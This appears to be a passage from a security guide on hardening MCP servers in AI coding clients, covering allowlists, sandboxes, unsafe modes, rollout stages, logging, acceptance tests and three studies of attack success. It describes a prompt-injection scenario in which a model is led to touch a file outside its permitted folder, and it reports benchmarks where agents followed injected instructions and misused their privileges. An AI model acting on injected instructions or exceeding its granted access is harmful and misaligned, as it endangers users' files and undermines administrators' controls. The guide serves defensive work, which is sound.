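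When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that would allow any shell command or any Python program, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. A client could treat launch rules similarly, for example by ignoring an entry that permits `npx` with any arguments unless the user has turned on a named exception. Some existing setups would stop working until their owners reviewed them.

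VS Code makes an approval override the standard setting for some sessions. In its Agents window, sessions that work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, always use "Allow all". The separate copy is a reason to skip approval for code edits, because bad ones are easier to discard. But it doesn't by itself stop an MCP server from sending an email or changing a database, and those actions also run without approval.

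A desktop client for developers should have an unsafe mode, because developers will otherwise get around blocks in ways that are harder to audit. The client's makers should record how often people use the mode and why. If half of a company's developers need the same exception, the default is wrong, and the administrator should add the missing command or folder to the permitted list. The developers of a web application may need OX Security's flag in their own code, but the application's visitors should have no override.

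## Introducing the measures and testing that they work

If an administrator turned on a strict allowlist all at once, some legitimate servers would stop working, and nobody would know in advance which ones. Administrators therefore need to introduce the measures gradually in an existing product. The one exception is a web application that lets visitors supply launch commands. Its operator should block those commands immediately, because strangers could otherwise run programs throughout any trial period.

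### An order of work

| Stage | What happens to a server that breaks the new rule | What the stage reveals | Stop and repair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Nothing yet | Which servers people use, and who depends on them | Servers known to be running are missing from the list |
| Record | It starts, and the client logs that the rule would have blocked it | Mistakes in the rule | The rule would block a server worth keeping, or some clients send no records |
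| Warn | It starts, and the user sees the reason and the date when it will stop | Servers with no owner, and work the administrator didn't know about | Requests for approval pile up unanswered |
| Enforce for new installations | New and edited entries do not start | Whether people can get a server approved in reasonable time | People move to clients that the policy does not cover |
| Enforce for all | No unapproved server starts | Rare jobs that the earlier stages missed | An essential job fails and has no replacement |

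The list of servers should come from more than one source. The NSA recommends scanning the network regularly for unauthorised servers and comparing the results over time because servers may change ports. In InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer describes finding a test tool that accepted connections from the company's internal network without a login. The team closed it in twenty minutes, but found it only when assessing the company's use of MCP. Network scans do not find stdio servers, which open no port. To find those, the administrator needs the clients' configuration files and a record of the programs that clients start. Claude Code can log the names of the servers and tools people use if an administrator turns on that detail in its monitoring.

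The client records what a launch rule would block by evaluating the rule before each start, logging the result and starting the server anyway. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describes a similar "learning mode" for Copilot's sandbox on Windows. Its permissive setting allows and records file and process access that the sandbox would normally block. Network restrictions stay in force, but users lose the normal file protection, so an administrator should limit this setting to a small group and a fixed period. GitHub's reference describes no equivalent for the MCP allowlist, so an administrator can compare a proposed allowlist with the inventory instead.

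The recording period has to be long enough to catch infrequent jobs. The engineer at InfoQ allows two to three weeks to establish how each server normally behaves, but a server used only for month-end accounts might not run in that time.

Most products have no setting that enforces a rule only for new installations. An administrator can get the same effect by putting the exact command of every acceptable existing server on the allowlist and marking some approvals as temporary. An edited command no longer matches, so it counts as new. To enforce the rule for everyone, the administrator removes the temporary approvals, one team at a time. If an essential job fails, restoring that one approval is much safer than restoring the old policy.

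InfoQ's engineer orders the work by type of control: logins and network isolation in the first week, source code checks in the second, limits on outbound connections in the third, and approval of changed tool definitions from the fourth. An organisation can combine the two approaches by taking each control through the stages in the table, starting with the easiest, though this will probably take more than four weeks.

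### What a client, an SDK and the protocol can change

Most of these measures need only a new version of the client. The client can check a command, compare a package's hash, start the server in a sandbox, ask the user for consent and write a log without changing the messages it exchanges with the server.

| Where the change happens | What it can add | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| One client | Launch rules, package checks, sandboxing, dialogs, unsafe modes and logs | People who use that client |
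| An SDK release | A default that refuses commands outside a manifest, or a required flag | Users of applications whose developers upgrade |
| A protocol revision | Requirements for every client, and a common format for permissions or publishers' attestations | Users of clients and servers that adopt the revision |

Publishers of local servers would have to list the permissions in a common format in the package or a registry, since a protocol message would arrive only after the server has started.

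The TypeScript SDK's automatic mode starts a server twice for one connection. Both copies run under the same restrictions if the client checks the command and adds the sandbox wrapper before calling the SDK. If the client tries to confine the process only after the SDK has connected, the short-lived first copy has already run without a sandbox.

### Keeping old servers working

Launch rules and sandboxes take effect before the client and server negotiate a protocol version, so they work with servers written before the July 2026 revision. An organisation should still introduce the security rules and the new revision at different times, because either can produce the same "could not connect" message, and changing both at once makes the cause harder to find.

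The inventory should record which connection scheme each server uses. The client can keep using the `initialize` handshake for older servers and pin the new revision only for servers tested with it. Remote servers may also use an older HTTP transport, which MCP retains for compatibility, according to Padilla. If an old server cannot run in the normal sandbox, the administrator can put it in its own container or grant a named exception with an expiry date. If a connection fails, the client should never retry it without the sandbox.

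New client versions can also change how a policy works. Claude Code 2.1.259 exempted most servers in `managed-mcp.json` from the allowlist, and according to Anthropic, version 2.1.305 extended the exemption to servers that use placeholders only in their environment variables. VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a newly published extension version (GitHub, 2026), which leaves some time to withdraw a bad release but very little to test a release before it is installed.

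Old clients can be a bigger problem than old servers. Once an administrator adds sandbox rules to GitHub's managed settings, GitHub blocks connections from versions of the Copilot command-line tool before 1.0.93 and of VS Code before 1.141.0. The administrator should therefore first check which client versions people have.

### Central policy and local exceptions

Under a central policy, a developer's own settings cannot loosen the organisation's rules. Copilot accepts policies from three sources, which GitHub (2026) ranks in this order: device management, GitHub's server, and a file on the computer. The highest-ranked source applies for most settings, but an MCP server has to pass every allowlist, so adding another file cannot permit more servers. A server on any denylist is blocked, unless it is built into Copilot.

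By contrast, Claude Code uses only one policy source by default and ignores any others that deliver a policy to the same machine, according to Anthropic. If an administrator puts the allowlist in one source and the ban on unsafe mode in another, only one may take effect. An optional setting combines the sources.

Policy changes also take time to reach users. Copilot fetches its policy when a user signs in and refreshes it every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), so an emergency block may take up to an hour to reach an open session. Administrators can require a fresh copy at each startup, but VS Code then blocks Copilot's features until the download succeeds, so nobody can start using them offline.

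Large organisations need some exceptions, and GitHub lets administrators choose which settings a team may replace. This helps them test a rule with one team, but a team's sandbox settings replace the whole central set. If a team copies only the line it wants to change, it loses every other sandbox restriction.

No team can lift a central ban on bypass mode. GitHub has also closed a gap in the ban since June, and its current reference lists narrower options such as `--allow-all-tools` among those that no longer have any effect. The ban covers only the interactive clients, according to GitHub (2026). Administrators can also require fresh approval for particular operations, even in bypass mode.

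In Copilot's cloud sessions, the MCP lists do not cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles, so GitHub suggests using a firewall to block the domains those servers need to start. In VS Code, the older Local harness does not enforce some of the central sandbox and permission rules, and a temporary setting lets an organisation keep it as the default.

### From installation to a denied action

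Suppose Tom wants to use `archive`, an invented local server that compresses old reports. His administrator has approved one version, with access to `/Users/tom/Reports` but not to the network. Later, the model reads a report that contains a prompt injection and calls the server to also compress a contract from Tom's Documents folder. Tom approves the call without noticing the path.

| Step | Decision | What the client or sandbox logs |
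|---|---|---|
| Installation dialog | Tom reads the full command and approves it | Tom's account, the command and the time |
| Launch rule | The command matches the approved entry, so the launch may continue | The rule's identifier and "allowed" |
| Package check | The hash matches the approved release | The package, version and hash |
| Sandbox setup | The sandbox is available, so the client starts the server | The permitted folder and "no network" |
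| Tool list | The descriptions match the approved fingerprint | The protocol version and fingerprint |
| Tool call | Tom approves the request | The tool, the path and "approved by user" |
| File access | The operating system refuses to open the contract | The path and "denied by sandbox" |

The launch rule and package check could not have stopped this, because Tom was using the right program and its code had not changed. Asking for his approval did not stop it either, but the sandbox protected the file.

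The entries should share a session identifier, so an investigator can connect the denied read to Tom's approval and to the report the model had just opened. The NSA's analysts recommend logging the exact parameters and identities for every tool call and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a saved result is genuine, so the log doesn't need to contain the results themselves.

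Privacy defaults can hinder investigations. Copilot leaves out tool arguments, denied resources and users' identities by default, and administrators can choose to include identities without the other two. Under these defaults, Tom's company might be able to see that the sandbox had blocked something, but not which file or whose session.

The last entry also takes extra work to produce, because the operating system returns the error to the server, and the client may receive only a vague message that the call failed. The sandbox software has to report the denial separately.

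### Acceptance tests with harmless stand-ins

A policy can reach a computer without taking effect there, so the VS Code documentation advises administrators to try a harmless operation that the policy should block. It also recommends recording the client, account, harness and machine used for each test.

The tests below use a small script that adds the current time to a marker file as soon as it starts. The reviewer should first approve the script and check that the time appears, because a broken script would otherwise look like a blocked one.

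| Test | What the reviewer does | Result required to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted command | Adds the script under an unapproved command, through every route the product offers | The client refuses and logs the attempt, and no new time appears |
| Changed package | Approves a test package containing the script, changes one comment in its code, and starts it again | The client asks again before a new time appears |
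| File outside the folder | Has the script try to read two dummy text files, one inside the permitted folder and one outside | Only the file inside opens |
| Unsafe mode | Turns the mode on and off on a disposable machine, with one harmless call in between | A log on another machine shows who turned it on, what it removed and when it ended |

The changed package should keep the same name and version number, so that only its contents differ. The reviewer should test a changed tool description separately. InfoQ's engineer recommends automatically accepting "cosmetic" changes to tool definitions so that reviewers do not start approving everything. This is reasonable for spacing but risky for wording, because the model reads the descriptions and even a short addition can be an instruction.

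The script should try to read the files itself, without a request from the model. If the reviewer instead asks the model to open the outside file and the model declines, the sandbox has not been tested. The reviewer should also make the sandbox unavailable on a test machine and confirm that the server does not start. Copilot's `failIfUnavailable` setting blocks all model and tool use in this situation if the administrator also requires the sandbox.

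To check `managed-mcp.json`, Anthropic suggests listing the active servers and then trying to add a remote server at a made-up address, which Claude Code should refuse before contacting anything. This confirms that Claude Code has read the file, but it does not test a local launch. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's logs can include a summary of the policy in force. The documentation does not cover whether the logs record someone turning on bypass mode, so the unsafe-mode test is particularly useful for Copilot. Reviewers should repeat all the tests before distributing a new client version.

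### What three studies measured

Acceptance tests can confirm that a product follows its rules, but they can't show how often attacks succeed against it. Three studies measured parts of this in 2026.

#### Attacks on three MCP applications

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the Cursor editor. It ran each applicable attack 15 times per product and used a language model to judge the results. The table gives the average success rates without added defences.

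| Where the weakness lay | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Connection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host computer and its configuration | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

These averages depend on which attacks the researchers chose, so they do not measure a user's chance of being attacked successfully. A low rate for one attack also does not always mean that the platform blocked it. OpenAI's platform scored 0% for instructions hidden in a file, but the model tried to follow them and failed because the file paths were wrong.

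The researchers also added two filters that inspect an agent's interactions for attacks, and tested them on 11 attack types. MCIP, designed for MCP, stopped an average of 17.9% of attacks, and FAN, designed for agents in general, stopped 28.9%. FAN does not cover two of the attack types, which count as zero in its average. Without them, the average would be about 35%, which is still too low to rely on.

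The attack in which a server changes a tool after approval succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on Claude Desktop and Cursor, and 73.3% on OpenAI's platform. That is a good reason to compare tool fingerprints, but Yang and colleagues did not test that defence. Claude Desktop refused their sandbox-escape attack all 15 times, but this does not show whether an operating-system sandbox would have stopped the attack. The test software handled approval prompts itself, so the study contains no evidence about users' decisions.

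#### Agents with real privileges

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, connected four models to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools, including servers for files, email and cloud systems. Their test system, GrantBox, generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious instructions. The researchers inserted five randomly chosen malicious instructions into each ordinary request, one at a time, for a total of 500 attacks per model in each of two ways of working.

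On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agents chose each step as they went, compared with 79.05% when they wrote a full plan first. The overall average was 84.80%. Planning helped Gemini 3 Flash most, reducing its attack success rate from 94.6% to 74.6%, but attacks on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded slightly more often with a plan.

The researchers ran the servers in a container to protect their own systems and to reset the environment after each attack. They tested no added defences, so the study is strong evidence that these models could not be relied on to limit their own privileges, but it doesn't show how well a sandbox or approval prompt would have limited the damage. The attacks were also carefully crafted, so rates in everyday use should be lower.

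#### Servers on the public internet

Padilla searched eleven sources for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414 of them with software that sent harmless probes. He manually verified and reported 68 vulnerabilities. Across the 640 servers, he counted 687 tools that offered to run shell commands without a login.

Some of the 91.8% of tested servers that lacked OAuth used other credentials, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the one scan for which Padilla reports this figure, 106 of 464 servers (23%) allowed tool calls without any credentials. Three days later, 41.6% of the 464 had disappeared, so an inventory of remote servers can go out of date within days.

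Padilla also looked for servers that changed their tools, by comparing two tool lists taken 30 seconds apart or before and after a call. A server that waited longer to change its tools would have passed. He excluded local stdio servers, so his results don't show how safe they are.

#### Which measures the studies tested

| Measure | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|---|
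| The model's own refusal | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Filters on an agent's interactions | Two tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Logins for remote servers | Only through attacks on the connection | Not tested | Tested |
| Detecting changed tools | Tested the attack, without fingerprints | Not tested | Checked servers for changes |
| Launch allowlists and manifests | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
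| Package hashes and signatures | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Operating-system sandboxes for local servers | Not tested separately | Used only to protect the test system | Not tested |
| Users' approval decisions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unsafe modes and their logs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The studies therefore offer much better evidence of the problem than of the remedies for local servers. AgentBound's trial of access policies against several malicious servers comes closer to testing a remedy, but it was small. A more useful study would run the same attacks and legitimate tasks with each measure on and off, then count the attacks the measure stopped and the tasks it broke.
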